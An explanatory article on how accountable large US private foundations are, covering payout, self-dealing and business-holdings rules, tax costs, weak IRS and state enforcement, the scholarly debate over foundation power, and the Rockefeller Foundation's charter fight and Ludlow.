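# The accountability of large foundations built on technology fortunes

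## What a private foundation is and who can hold it to account

A private foundation is a US charity that gets its money mainly from one person, family or company. Most foundations invest that money and give part of it away each year as grants to other charities. Private foundations filed 103,968 returns with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, for tax year 2020 and reported assets of $1.27 trillion, according to the IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2020* (2024). The largest foundations, those with at least $100 million in assets, filed 1.5% of the returns for tax year 2022 but held 68.3% of the assets, according to the IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026).

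Oil, steel and car fortunes paid for the large American foundations of the twentieth century, and technology fortunes have since paid for others. Microsoft shares made the Gates Foundation possible, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have given rise to charities, funds and pledges. The people who run such institutions help decide, with support from the tax system, which diseases, schools and research fields get money, but no voter, customer or shareholder can remove them.

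Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who has the power to correct or punish it. A foundation that publishes a frank account of its failures every year is transparent, but it is not accountable if no reader can do anything about those failures.

### The checks a foundation lacks

Governments face elections, and a company that makes bad products loses customers. If the company's managers waste money, shareholders can vote out the directors. If the shareholders are slow to act, an outsider can buy enough of the cheap shares to replace the management. These checks on companies exist, even though they often work badly. Some technology founders, for example, hold special shares that outvote everyone else's.

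A private foundation has no paying customers or owners to hold it to account. The people who receive its grants usually hope for another, so they have little reason to complain, and because they pay nothing, they have nothing to withhold if they do. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* defines a nonprofit as an organisation that may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. The paper presents this rule as a way of committing managers to spend the income on charity. The rule also means that nobody outside has a financial stake in how well the managers spend it, and nobody can buy the foundation and run it better.

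A foundation with an endowment already has its money, so it doesn't have to keep donors, as charities that rely on donations do. Its board also usually chooses its own new members.

### Four legal vehicles

In American tax law, a private foundation is any charity exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) that fits none of the "public charity" categories, as an IRS technical guide explains. A charity typically qualifies as public by getting about a third of its income from the general public or government. Hospitals, universities and churches qualify by what they do. An organization called a foundation can also be a public charity, as the OpenAI Foundation is, the tax scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

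A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants later, with no deadline. The charity, called the sponsor, legally owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, but rarely does. A philanthropic LLC is an ordinary limited liability company that its owner uses for giving. It is not a charity, so it can make grants, invest in businesses and pay for political campaigns from the same funds.

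| | Private foundation | Public charity | Donor-advised fund | Philanthropic LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | About 5% of investment assets a year | No minimum | No minimum for the account | No minimum |
| Disclosure | Public Form 990-PF, with grants, investments, pay and large donors | Public Form 990, with finances, pay and larger grants; donors can stay anonymous | Sponsor's Form 990 only, which does not link grants to accounts | No public return |
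| Self-dealing | Near-total ban, with penalty taxes | Insider deals are legal at a fair price; penalty tax on any excess | No grants, loans or pay to the donor or the donor's family | No charity rule |
| Business holdings | Generally 20% of voting stock, counting insiders' shares | Generally no limit | Same 20% limit as a foundation | No limit |
| Political spending | No campaign spending; penalty tax on lobbying | No campaign spending; limited lobbying | Same as the sponsoring charity | Free to lobby and back candidates, within election law |

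The IRS says it treats private foundations more strictly because so few people support and control them. That reasoning applies just as well to a donor-advised fund with one rich donor, or to an LLC with one owner. The fund gets lighter treatment because its sponsor pools many donors, and the LLC because its owner never sought tax exemption for it. A founder who dislikes the rules for private foundations can therefore use a donor-advised fund or an LLC instead.

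Despite the ban on lobbying, a private foundation may pay for non-partisan policy research and give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as the foundation does not earmark the money for lobbying.

The self-dealing rule is stricter. Insiders, whom the tax code calls disqualified persons, include substantial contributors and the foundation's managers, according to an IRS training text. Their close relatives also count. A foundation generally may not buy a building from its founder, even at a bargain price. An insider who breaks the rule owes 10% of the amount involved for each year until the deal is corrected, and a manager who knowingly took part owes 5%, under the rates in the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*. Insiders who do not undo the deal owe a further tax of 200%. An exception that matters a good deal in practice lets a foundation pay insiders, including founders'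 children, reasonable compensation for personal services that its work requires. Nonprofit Issues' *Ready Reference Page No. 58* mentions a case in which the exception did not cover property maintenance, because the work was neither professional nor managerial.

The business holdings rule matters most to someone whose fortune is one company's stock. Congress wrote it in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a business by moving it into a foundation, as an IRS memorandum explains. The 20% ceiling covers the combined holdings of the foundation and all its insiders, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*. If a founder has 15% of the votes, the foundation can hold only 5%. If the founder has 30%, the foundation can hold only the 2% that the law always permits. The ceiling rises to 35% if outsiders have effective control of the company, as the IRS explains in *Excess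 business holdings of private foundation defined*. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. After that it faces a 10% tax on the value of the excess, and Eldar and Ørberg put the eventual penalty at up to 200%. Public charities face few such limits, so a charity can control an AI company.

### The payout rule on a $10 billion foundation

Congress wanted to prevent foundations from investing gifts and never spending anything. The steps below follow *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, a guide from the Council on Foundations, the foundations' own membership association.

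A foundation whose investments had an average market value of $10 billion over 12 months, and earned $500 million net of expenses, would have to distribute at least $485.55 million. Its offices and equipment don't count towards the $10 billion, because it uses them directly for charity. The foundation first subtracts 1.5% for the cash it needs on hand, which leaves $9.85 billion, and then takes 5% of that, which is $492.5 million. Finally, it subtracts the excise tax on its investment income, which is a flat 1.39% according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*, or $6.95 million in this case.

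A foundation has until the end of the following tax year to pay out the required minimum. If it spends more than the minimum, it can carry the excess forward for five years. The median payout for tax year 2022 was 5.71%, according to IRS figures, so a typical foundation stays fairly close to the minimum. A foundation that earns 7% a year and pays out 5% will keep growing, and the law sets no date by which it must close.

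Grants make up most of what counts towards the minimum. Reasonable administrative costs of charitable work, including salaries, rent and travel, also count. So do the costs of programmes the foundation runs itself, buildings it buys for charitable use, and loans or investments it makes mainly for a charitable purpose. It can also get credit now for money it sets aside for a major project over as long as 60 months. Overheads count only so far as they serve the charitable work. The Treasury Department's *Reg. 53.4942(a)-3 Qualifying distributions defined* gives an example of a foundation with $20,000 of overhead, which can count only the tenth attributable to the staff who run a grant programme.

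A grant to a donor-advised fund also counts toward the requirement. The Council on Foundations' guide lists grants to public charities as qualifying, with exceptions mainly for charities that the foundation or its insiders control. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund is a public charity that the foundation does not control, at least on paper. So the foundation in the example could move $485.55 million into an account in December, meet its duty in full, and then recommend no grants from the account for twenty years. Congress recognized a similar problem with foundations giving to each other. According to a 1969 House report, reproduced in an IRS training text, a gift to another private foundation generally does not satisfy the requirement. Under the present rules, such a gift counts only if the recipient soon spends the money, but nobody has to show that a donor-advised fund has done so.

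A foundation that distributes $100 million too little owes 30% of the shortfall, or $30 million, for each year or part of a year that the shortfall remains. If it has not made up the difference 90 days after the IRS notifies it, it owes a further 100%, or $100 million. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* gives these rates, and under the Treasury regulation the penalties do not count as charitable spending. The penalties are steep enough that a competent foundation will not miss the target on purpose. But the foundation pays them, so a failure by its managers reduces the money available for charity. The managers owe nothing under this rule, although the Council on Foundations warns that a state attorney general might pursue them for the amount.

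### What a gift of stock costs the public

Technology founders mostly give shares, and the tax treatment depends on which vehicle receives them. A founder who sold $1 billion of stock that had cost almost nothing would owe federal tax of 23.8% on the gain, or about $238 million. The rate combines the top capital gains rate of 20% with a 3.8% tax on investment income.

If the founder gives the shares to a public charity or a donor-advised fund, nobody pays that $238 million. The charity can sell the shares tax-free, and the founder can deduct their full $1 billion market value. Since the start of 2026, a deduction has saved the richest taxpayers at most 35 cents per dollar deducted, so this one is worth up to $350 million, ignoring a small floor below which gifts are not deductible.

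Listed shares given to a private foundation get almost the same treatment. The foundation owes a 1.39% excise tax on the gain when it sells them, here $13.9 million, and the full-value deduction stops once the founder and close family have given a tenth of the company's stock. If the shares are unlisted, the founder can deduct only their original cost, which here is close to zero. If the founder gives the same unlisted shares to a donor-advised fund, with an appraisal, the deduction is again their full market value. Anyone who got rich at a start-up that has not yet listed therefore has a strong reason to choose a donor-advised fund, which has no payout rule.

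Moving the shares into an LLC changes very little for tax purposes. The founder still effectively owns them, gets no deduction, and pays tax on any sale. The public bears a cost only when the LLC gives shares or cash to a charity, and then the rules for that charity apply.

| Recipient of $1 billion in shares | Capital gains tax avoided, less excise tax | Most the deduction can save | Federal revenue forgone, at most |
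|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity or donor-advised fund, listed or unlisted | $238 million | $350 million | $588 million |
| Private foundation, listed | $224 million | $350 million | $574 million |
| Private foundation, unlisted | $224 million | About zero | $224 million |
| Philanthropic LLC, before it gives to charity | Zero | Zero | Zero |

These are upper estimates, and for the biggest donors they are probably well above the truth. Each year, a donor can deduct gifts of appreciated stock only up to 30% of income for a public charity, or 20% for a private foundation, and unused deductions expire after five more years. To use all of a $1 billion deduction for a gift to a foundation, a founder would need $5 billion of income over six years. Many founders have far more wealth in shares than they have income, so they will lose much of the deduction. The capital gains figure also assumes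 that they would otherwise have sold the shares. Someone who holds shares until death avoids tax on the gain, because heirs inherit the shares at their current value for tax purposes. However, the table omits a possible estate tax saving, since a lifetime gift to charity removes the shares from an estate that the government could tax at 40%.

When a founder donates listed shares that they would otherwise have sold, the public forgoes tax revenue worth roughly a quarter of the shares' value if the founder doesn't use the deduction, and nearly three-fifths if the founder does. The founder or the founder's board still decides how all of the money is used.

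### Who enforces the rules

The IRS has the most specific powers but rarely uses them. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* reports that the agency examined 77 returns in fiscal year 2025 in a group that includes the private foundation return, Form 990-PF, and three less common forms. That is equivalent to fewer than one in 1,300 of the 103,968 foundation returns for 2020. The IRS's *Compliance presence* puts the audit rate for individuals with incomes of $10 million or more at 6.6% for tax year 2021. The two rates are calculated somewhat differently, and the IRS does not show how often it examines the largest foundations, but these limitations are unlikely to account for a nearly ninety-fold gap. The IRS also examined 188 returns on Form 4720, which charities and their insiders use to report penalty taxes such as those for self-dealing.

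Audits of other charities also rose sharply in the same year. Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), a law firm's reading of the same data, puts the increase at 33.48% for the forms that public charities and other exempt organisations file. That increase was from a tiny base. MinistryWatch, which reports on Christian charities, gives 666 such audits in 2024 and 1,020 in 2023, so the 889 in 2025 were still below the 2023 level. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, shows 15% fewer completed examinations of exempt organisations in 2025 than in 2021. Examinations led the IRS to revoke 44 exemptions in 2025, out of about 1.9 million exempt organisations. The Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division had been hiring, but 723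 of its employees, about 32%, took offers to leave between January 2025 and January 2026.

Even a thorough audit covers only part of what a foundation does. The auditor's job is to check whether a grant served a charitable purpose, not whether it was wise or did harm. The audit can end in anything from no change to a tax bill or the loss of exemption (Young 2026, *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS*). Because the IRS answers to the president, there is also a risk that it will punish foundations for the wrong reasons. Fox Rothschild reads the current administration's public statements as a sign that it has shifted its attention towards left-leaning organisations and those of its political adversaries.

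State attorneys general have broader authority and can sue to recover misspent money, remove directors and enforce the purposes in a charity's founding documents. Voters elect most attorneys general, which gives the public an indirect say. But supervising charities is a small part of an attorney general's work, and a large foundation may operate mostly outside the state that supervises it.

Courts can order almost any remedy, but only if someone with standing, the legal right to sue, brings a case. For charities, standing belongs mainly to the attorneys general, though directors can usually sue their fellow directors too. The people a foundation is supposed to help usually cannot sue, because courts treat them as an indefinite public. Donors also have limited rights to sue. In a 1997 case, the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the Herzog Foundation could not sue the University of Bridgeport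 over the use of a restricted gift, because the foundation had reserved no right to do so. Taxpayers also have difficulty challenging someone else's tax exemption. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), the US Supreme Court turned away parents of Black children who argued that the IRS was failing to deny exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools.

People without enforcement powers can appeal to the officials who have them. In April 2025, legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees published Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose OpenAI's planned restructuring. The signatories could present evidence and argue their case, but the decision to act belonged to the two attorneys general.

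The remaining checks on a foundation are its board and the press. Directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty, and they can dismiss a chief executive or stop a programme at any time. Only they can routinely correct a foundation's errors of judgement, as opposed to its breaches of law. But a living founder often sits on the board and has picked the other members. Journalists can use Form 990-PF to trace a foundation's grants and salaries, and foundations care about their reputations. Journalists can find out much less about an LLC. In either case, they have to persuade someone else to correct the problems they report.

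### Three questions for each case

The legal rules are therefore a poor guide to how accountable a particular foundation is. The foundation's record is better evidence, and three questions help in assessing it.

An assessment of a foundation's accountability should name the particular people who could correct the foundation, such as a living donor, an independent director or an attorney general, and say whether they have ever used that power. An unused power may still deter, but that is difficult to prove.

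Mission drift occurs when an institution's activities depart from its stated purpose or its donor's instructions. Checking for it means comparing the founding documents with later spending. This is harder when the purpose is vague, since a foundation for "the well-being of mankind" can do nearly anything without drifting. Drift is not always bad, because the world changes and some donors' instructions become outdated.

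A grant can change where governments spend, what scientists study or which policies officials consider, and its effect may be much larger than the amount of money involved. How a foundation has changed public priorities is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe what a school system or a research field would have done without the money. The best evidence comes from cases where public money followed private money, or where a foundation withdrew and others had to decide whether to continue the work.

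## The argument over whether foundations should answer to the public

Critics and defenders mostly agree that outsiders have little power to correct foundations. They disagree about whether this is a defect and, if so, what could make up for it.

### Posner's charge

Around the start of 2007, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made a blunt case against foundations on a blog he wrote with the economist Gary Becker. He argued that a perpetual foundation competes for neither capital nor customers and, unlike the hereditary monarch he compared it to, faces no political control. He added that outsiders can't easily compare foundations, except on the share of spending that goes to administration.

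Becker, who was more favourable to foundations, had argued in *Buffett and Giving* (2006) that competition among foundations and other charities makes private giving more effective than public giving. Posner agreed that foundations usefully break up what would otherwise be a government monopoly on giving. But he put little weight on competition among universities and others for foundation grants, because they compete for government grants too.

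Posner recognized that if nobody disciplines foundations, as his theory holds, they ought to be full of scandal, and most are not. He suggested that trustees have their prestige at stake, and that the law makes foundations give away most of their income, which leaves less for the staff to take. These constraints may explain why theft is so rare, but they give nobody much reason to choose good grants over merely respectable ones. Posner did not want to ban perpetual foundations, because he thought a ban would be paternalistic and the government spending they replace might be even less efficient.

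*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply in Boston Review by someone who had recently joined a foundation, rejects Posner's description of foundations as "completely irresponsible" by comparing them to federal judges like Posner himself. It argues that judges don't face elections but still care about their reputations and worry about what legislators might do. Foundations have more to fear, according to the reply, because no legal doctrine protects them from an irritated Congress. The reply treats accountability as vulnerability to other people's opinions and potential control, whether or not anyone has a formal right to an explanation.

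Congress can punish foundations, and fear of new laws probably restrains them. But legislators are likely to punish what angers them, and a grant can be unpopular without being bad. The reply itself mentions that critics often accuse foundations of being too cautious about sensitive subjects. If the critics are right, informal pressure works partly by making foundations timid, which is a problem for anyone who defends foundations for their boldness.

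### Reich's discovery argument

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, accepts most of Posner's description. He argues that citizens in a democracy should have an equal opportunity for political influence, and that a large foundation gives its donor far more than an equal share. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article based on his book *Just Giving*, he also argues that the tax deduction subsidises a freedom donors already had to give their money away. He puts the cost of subsidies for charitable gifts at more than $50 billion in federal revenue in 2016. Abolishing them would not fully resolve his objection, because the very rich would still have far more power than anyone else.

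Reich nevertheless thinks foundations can support democracy. His essay "What Are Foundations For?", excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), gives two reasons. One, the pluralism argument, is that foundations weaken government orthodoxy because many different donors decide what counts as a public good and pay for it. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* adds that foundations can shelter minority views and meet needs that majorities neglect.

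One problem with pluralism is that the variety comes from rich people's preferences. There may also be less variety than one would expect from the number of foundations. In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) used tax returns to trace nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. Two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times more likely to share another than two funders picked at random. The top 200 funders, 0.3% of the total, gave 66% of the money.

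Reich's other reason, the discovery argument, carries more of the weight. It has five steps:

1. A democratic government wants to improve people's lives but does not know the best way, and the best way changes over time. It therefore needs a steady supply of experiments.
2. Experiments often fail, and some take decades. Voters punish officials for waste and investors punish companies for slow returns, so governments and companies run too few.
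3. Foundations answer to neither voters nor investors and can last for decades, so they can afford failure and delay.
4. Foundations use this freedom to pay for long, risky experiments, and different donors try different things.
5. Governments or companies take over what works. Once a government runs a programme, voters can hold officials responsible for it.

If all this is true, the public has a reason to tolerate foundations and perhaps to grant them privileges. Reich's main example is Andrew Carnegie's public libraries, which towns went on to fund with their own money.

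The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps. Freedom from punishment allows trustees to take risks, but it doesn't make them want to, since a trustee can approve safe grants for twenty years and lose nothing.

Handing a foundation's project over to government can also go wrong. Reich says the project "auditions" for public funding, which implies that officials judge it independently. *Policy Advocates*, Paul Brest's reply to Reich in Boston Review, treats advocacy for policy change as another way foundations add to pluralism. Such advocacy may well do so, but officials have less independent evidence when a foundation pays for a project's trial, its evaluation and the campaign for its adoption.

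Even if the argument is correct, it applies only to some foundations. Reich doubts that small family foundations can finance serious experiments, and he sees no reason to let any foundation last forever. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* goes further and suggests that people who want risk-taking may do better with a foundation that spends all its money and closes.

### How risky and long-term foundation grants are

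Reich presents discovery as the standard for judging foundations, and he doubts that most meet it. He quotes several insiders who agree. Edwin Embree, a foundation leader, complained in 1949 of an "ominous absence" of social pioneering. Gara LaMarche, a veteran of the Atlantic Philanthropies and the Open Society Institute, found foundations averse to risk and blamed boards full of "establishment types".

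There is better evidence that government avoids risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied 103,164 rounds of research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways, including whether the work disrupted earlier findings and whether the scientist had moved away from familiar topics. On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that NIH was too cautious.

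The study supports Reich's claim about government but gives less support to his explanation, because panels of scientists score NIH applications and voters influence them distantly at most. Many foundations also use expert reviewers and may be cautious for the same reason. Nobody seems to have run the same test on foundations' grants, so the evidence about them is less direct.

The most encouraging comparison is between NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy research charity that funds scientists for longer and with fewer conditions. A 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found that the institute's scientists took more risks and outperformed those on NIH grants. Nintil, a blog about research and technology, warns that the effect is almost too large to believe and that the institute backs a narrow elite, so the method might not work on a larger scale. The institute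 is also a medical research organisation for tax purposes, so it follows different rules from a private foundation. Longer funding may not be enough on its own. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) notes that, in theory, long-term rewards encourage risk-taking but can also encourage shirking, and that it is unclear to what extent longer grants make researchers bolder or just slow them down.

Most foundation grants come with much tighter terms. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) found that 57% of grants in the decade before the pandemic lasted more than one year and 21% were unrestricted, meaning that the recipient could decide how to use the money. Only 12.4% were both. A two-year grant counted as multiyear, so the 57% figure doesn't show how many grants were long enough for experiments that take decades. Most foundation chief executives in the survey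 favoured giving more long, unrestricted grants. The researchers found no major obstacle to doing so and concluded that most leaders had not made the change a priority. Such grants had still not become standard after the pandemic, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy*.

Foundations are more patient than these figures imply, because they often renew their grants. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69% of funding relationships continued the next year, and that a relationship that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90% chance of continuing. But the typical amount barely changed, even after seven years. A recipient can therefore expect a similar grant next year but has no promise of one, which suits steady work better than expensive, risky projects. Funders also gave 49% of their money within their home state, compared with the 4.5% expected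 if they had chosen recipients at random. This pattern suggests that funders often support people they already know, although local grants can still be bold.

In a 2015 survey by Open Road, which finances projects in unexpected trouble, 76% of 200 donors said they did not ask applicants what might go wrong, although both donors and recipients expected obstacles to derail one project in five, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reported. Open Road later analysed 102 applications for its help and found that funders had caused 46% of the problems, for instance by changing strategy or paying late, according to Devex's *How funders can get out of their own way*. Those projects were all in trouble already, so the figure can't show how often funders disrupt ordinary ones. Still, a funder that changes strategy halfway through a project gives up the main advantage that Reich credits to foundations.

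Private money does not always go first, though in Reich's model the foundation takes the early risk and the government follows. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) found that US government agencies had supported research on CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, at every level, including the basic biology, while philanthropies had concentrated on developing the technology.

Some projects fit the model. The Large Synoptic Survey Telescope was at first too risky for the National Science Foundation, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance, so private donors paid for the early work and federal agencies joined later. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the BRAIN Initiative, a large public and private programme of brain research, to a meeting that three private institutions organised in 2011. Supporters of science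 philanthropy tend to pick examples like these, so the examples are a poor guide to how often projects fit the model.

The typical foundation grant is therefore fairly short, restricted and likely to go to a familiar recipient. A defender could answer that discovery depends on rare successes, one of which may make up for hundreds of dull grants. That may justify the foundations that take risks, but it would do little to justify the rest. Reich concedes that if the critics are right about how foundations behave, foundations' special privileges are harder to defend.

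### Fleishman's case for insulation

Joel Fleishman, a Duke University professor and former foundation president, thinks most foundations do excellent work but hide too much of it, especially their failures (*A Plea for Transparency*, 2006, an excerpt from his book *The Foundation*). Because taxpayers forgo more than $20 billion a year for foundations, he thinks foundations owe the public an open account of their decisions. In the book, he calls them "the least accountable major institutions in America" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Renaissance Man on a Mission*, 2006). But he also argues that they need freedom and flexibility to serve society well, and he would oppose any law that regulated their choice of programmes.

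*Fleishman's World* (Eisenberg, 2007) credits Fleishman with courage for criticising foundations, but complains that his book is a "loving tribute" to the large ones and neglects what their elitism means for democracy. A harder problem lies in Fleishman's own argument that organisations make better decisions when informed outsiders scrutinise, challenge and compete with them, and that those operating in a vacuum often blunder. If so, insulation causes some of the failures he wants foundations to disclose. His solution is to let outsiders see and criticise almost everything while the foundation keeps the final decision. Its success depends on whether embarrassment alone can change a board's mind. Fleishman doubted that foundations would open up voluntarily after nearly a century of complaints, and he was willing to have the law force them to.

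### Good results and unequal relationships

People who take a results-first view of philanthropy judge a gift by how much good it does. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" that people who can prevent great suffering without giving up anything comparably important ought to do so. Effective altruists, whose movement Singer's work helped inspire, look for the ways of giving that do the most good per dollar. On this view, saving a million children matters much more than whether a foundation consults anyone about how to do it, and accountability is worth having when it prevents waste or error.

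A foundation that chooses how to measure its results and pays the evaluators may not notice that it is failing, and nobody else can make it stop. People who put results first can therefore ask for outside checks, so their view may support quite strong accountability. How strong that accountability should be depends on how often foundations make big mistakes and how quickly they correct them.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, who wrote *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, thinks that good results don't fully settle whether foundations should answer to the public. In an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), she describes two harms that can come with gifts that do a lot of good. One is that donors take control of decisions that citizens should share. Her main example is schools, where she thinks policymakers should answer to voters.

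The other harm is paternalism, by which Saunders-Hastings means trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their ability to choose as inferior. It doesn't require force. A donor who makes someone better off may also create an expectation that the recipient will defer to the donor's judgement. She doesn't object to every gift in kind, since donating vaccines may be the only way to get them to people who want them. But she worries that foreign donors can displace democratic decisions in the countries they help, or stop democratic accountability from taking hold. A vaccine programme could therefore respect every patient's choices and still make the government less accountable to its citizens.

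Sceptics ask whether Saunders-Hastings would rather have governments in charge, given how badly many of them treat their citizens. She replies that she wants the people affected to have more control, which need not always come through the state. Donors could, for example, attach fewer conditions to their gifts. Someone who puts results first might also say that parents whose child survives malaria won't mind much if the donor was overbearing. Saunders-Hastings can agree that the gift was worth having and still object that the donor was needlessly overbearing. The two views conflict only when giving recipients more control would produce worse results.

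### The donor's freedom

Other defenders of foundations think donors owe the public no justification, because people who are free to spend their fortunes on yachts are also free to spend them on charity. The economist Christopher Coyne calls foundations "an important form of voluntary choice in a free society", as Philanthropy Daily reports. In this view, a foundation's duty is to follow its donor's wishes. Philanthropy Roundtable's *You Can’t Take It With You* calls the legal scholar Ray Madoff "statist" for arguing that American law defers too much to the dead.

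Reich's point about subsidies is the natural objection, and the sums are large. A gift of listed shares can cost the Treasury up to nearly three-fifths of their value. *Money, Power, and Constraint* replies that the tax system favours rich people in many other ways, including low rates on capital gains, and that people who spend their own money on policy disclose less than foundations do. These points are a good reason to worry about other uses of wealth as well, but a weaker one for worrying less about foundations.

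Freedom is also a less convincing defence once the donor has died, and people who care about donors' wishes disagree about perpetual foundations. In *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* (Higgins and Joyce), Heather Higgins argues for limiting foundations' lives, quoting the philanthropist Julius Rosenwald, who wrote in 1930 that perpetual trusts were wasteful and often harmful. Philanthropy Daily argues that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the Pew Charitable Trusts have moved away from their founders' ideals. Posner had also noticed a leftward drift, and wondered why conservatives kept setting up perpetual foundations. He guessed that they cared more about perpetuating their names than their causes.

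### What each view predicts

Saunders-Hastings and the defenders of donor freedom make moral claims that no foundation's record could refute, but the record can show how often the harms they fear occur. The other views depend more directly on how foundations behave.

| View | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Posner | Foundations keep weak programmes going for years because nobody can stop them | Boards find and fix costly mistakes without outside pressure |
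| Reich | Foundations pay for long, risky trials, and governments freely adopt the ones that work | Foundations fund safe or fashionable projects, or push governments to adopt unproven ones |
| Saunders-Hastings | Donors' conditions override voters or recipients, even in successful programmes | Recipients set the terms, and can refuse money without serious loss |
| Fleishman | Insulated foundations succeed where pressure would have stopped them, and publicity corrects their errors | Foundations publish their failures and then repeat them |
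| Donor freedom | Foundations do well while they follow their donors' wishes, and worse after they drift | Foundations do more good after abandoning those wishes |
| Results first | Large measured benefits come from donors who consult few people | Programmes fail because donors ignored the people affected |

When a foundation corrects a mistake, the correction is evidence for Fleishman if its own directors acted on a published evaluation. If they acted only after Congress threatened a new law, it makes Posner's doubts about foundations left to themselves look stronger.

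## Rockefeller and Carnegie: the first industrial fortunes

Americans were arguing about whether foundations should answer to the public before the Rockefeller Foundation existed. In 1910 John D. Rockefeller, whose Standard Oil Company dominated the petroleum industry, asked Congress to charter a permanent foundation that could work on almost anything, anywhere. He and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie had already set up several charities with narrower purposes. Congress considered the request for three years, and by the end Rockefeller's advisers had offered elected officials more control over the proposed foundation than American law gives them over foundations today.

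### The charter fight

The bill, which Senator Jacob Gallinger introduced in March 1910, would have let the foundation promote "any and all of the elements of human progress". Jacob Schurman, the president of Cornell University, pointed out that under such a charter the foundation could campaign for or against free trade, or for either political party's programme.

Rockefeller's lawyer, Starr Murphy, replied that narrow purposes go out of date. He told a Senate committee that the foundation would file annual reports, and that Congress could amend or repeal the charter whenever it liked. Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski (2013), in *Democracy & Philanthropy*, the foundation's own centennial history, describe how criticism from people who should have been allies led Rockefeller's side to offer much more. A revised bill in 1911 contained four new controls:

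- The foundation's assets could not exceed about $100 million.
- It had to spend all its income.
- It had to spend its capital too after 50 years, or after 100 if Congress and two-thirds of the directors agreed to wait.
- A majority of nine outsiders could veto any new trustee. The nine were the US president, the chief justice, the president of the Senate, the speaker of the House, and the presidents of Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago.

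The veto was weaker than it looks, because the four public officials could not block anyone without the help of a university president, and Rockefeller had endowed the University of Chicago. The other limits would have made more difference. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Rockefeller gave it $35 million at the start and another $65 million one year later, which would have brought it up to the ceiling. He gave a further $82.8 million in 1919.

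The offer failed mainly because of Standard Oil. A week after Gallinger introduced the first bill, the Justice Department filed its Supreme Court brief arguing for the company's breakup. Attorney General George Wickersham asked President Taft why Congress should help perpetuate Rockefeller's wealth while the government was trying to destroy the company that had produced it. He warned that the influence of a few men with so much income to spend might be "in the highest degree corrupt." Taft agreed. Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho, who thought the foundation was a scheme to preserve Standard Oil, blocked the bill despite the concessions.

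The Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in May 1911, but distrust of Rockefeller remained. The House passed the bill to charter the Rockefeller Foundation by 152 votes to 65 in January 1913, and a Senate committee approved it by 10 to 4, but the session ended before the full Senate voted.

Murphy had advised from the beginning that New York would probably grant a charter easily, and that it would be nearly as good as a federal one. The governor signed the charter on 14 May 1913, with none of the four controls that some senators had thought too weak. Congress had little bargaining power because Rockefeller could get what he needed from a state. Abrahamson and colleagues think a federal charter would probably have brought much more oversight, but might also have made philanthropy more political.

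### Ludlow and the foundation's labour inquiry

The foundation was less than a year old when its founder's business drew it into a scandal. In September 1913, about 9,000 coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike, mainly for the right to organise. The biggest employer was the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, and Rockefeller was its largest shareholder. His son, John D. Rockefeller Jr., oversaw the family's interest in the company and was the foundation's president.

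On 20 April 1914, the Colorado National Guard and company guards attacked the strikers' tent colony at Ludlow with machine guns. The tents burned. About 21 people died, including miners' wives and children, according to an archived encyclopaedia article, *Ludlow Massacre*.

Rockefeller Jr. had not ordered the attack, but he had backed the managers throughout the strike. The federal *Report on the Colorado Strike* (West, 1915) quotes an October 1913 letter in which he promised to "stand by you to the end". After Ludlow he hired a publicist, Ivy Lee, whose bulletins presented a year's pay for union officials as nine weeks' pay. The bulletins went out under the mine operators' name, and nobody corrected the figure until federal investigators exposed it that December.

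That same summer, Rockefeller Jr. planned a large foundation-funded study of labour relations. He chose William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister and later prime minister, to run it. On 1 August 1914, before King had started, Rockefeller Jr. wrote to ask him to outline an organisation through which the Colorado miners could raise grievances. He wanted to discuss the outline with the company's officers. King suggested that the company negotiate with its own employees, as a middle course between dealing with each worker separately and recognising a national union. He also predicted that unemployment after the war in Europe would weaken the unions' demand for recognition.

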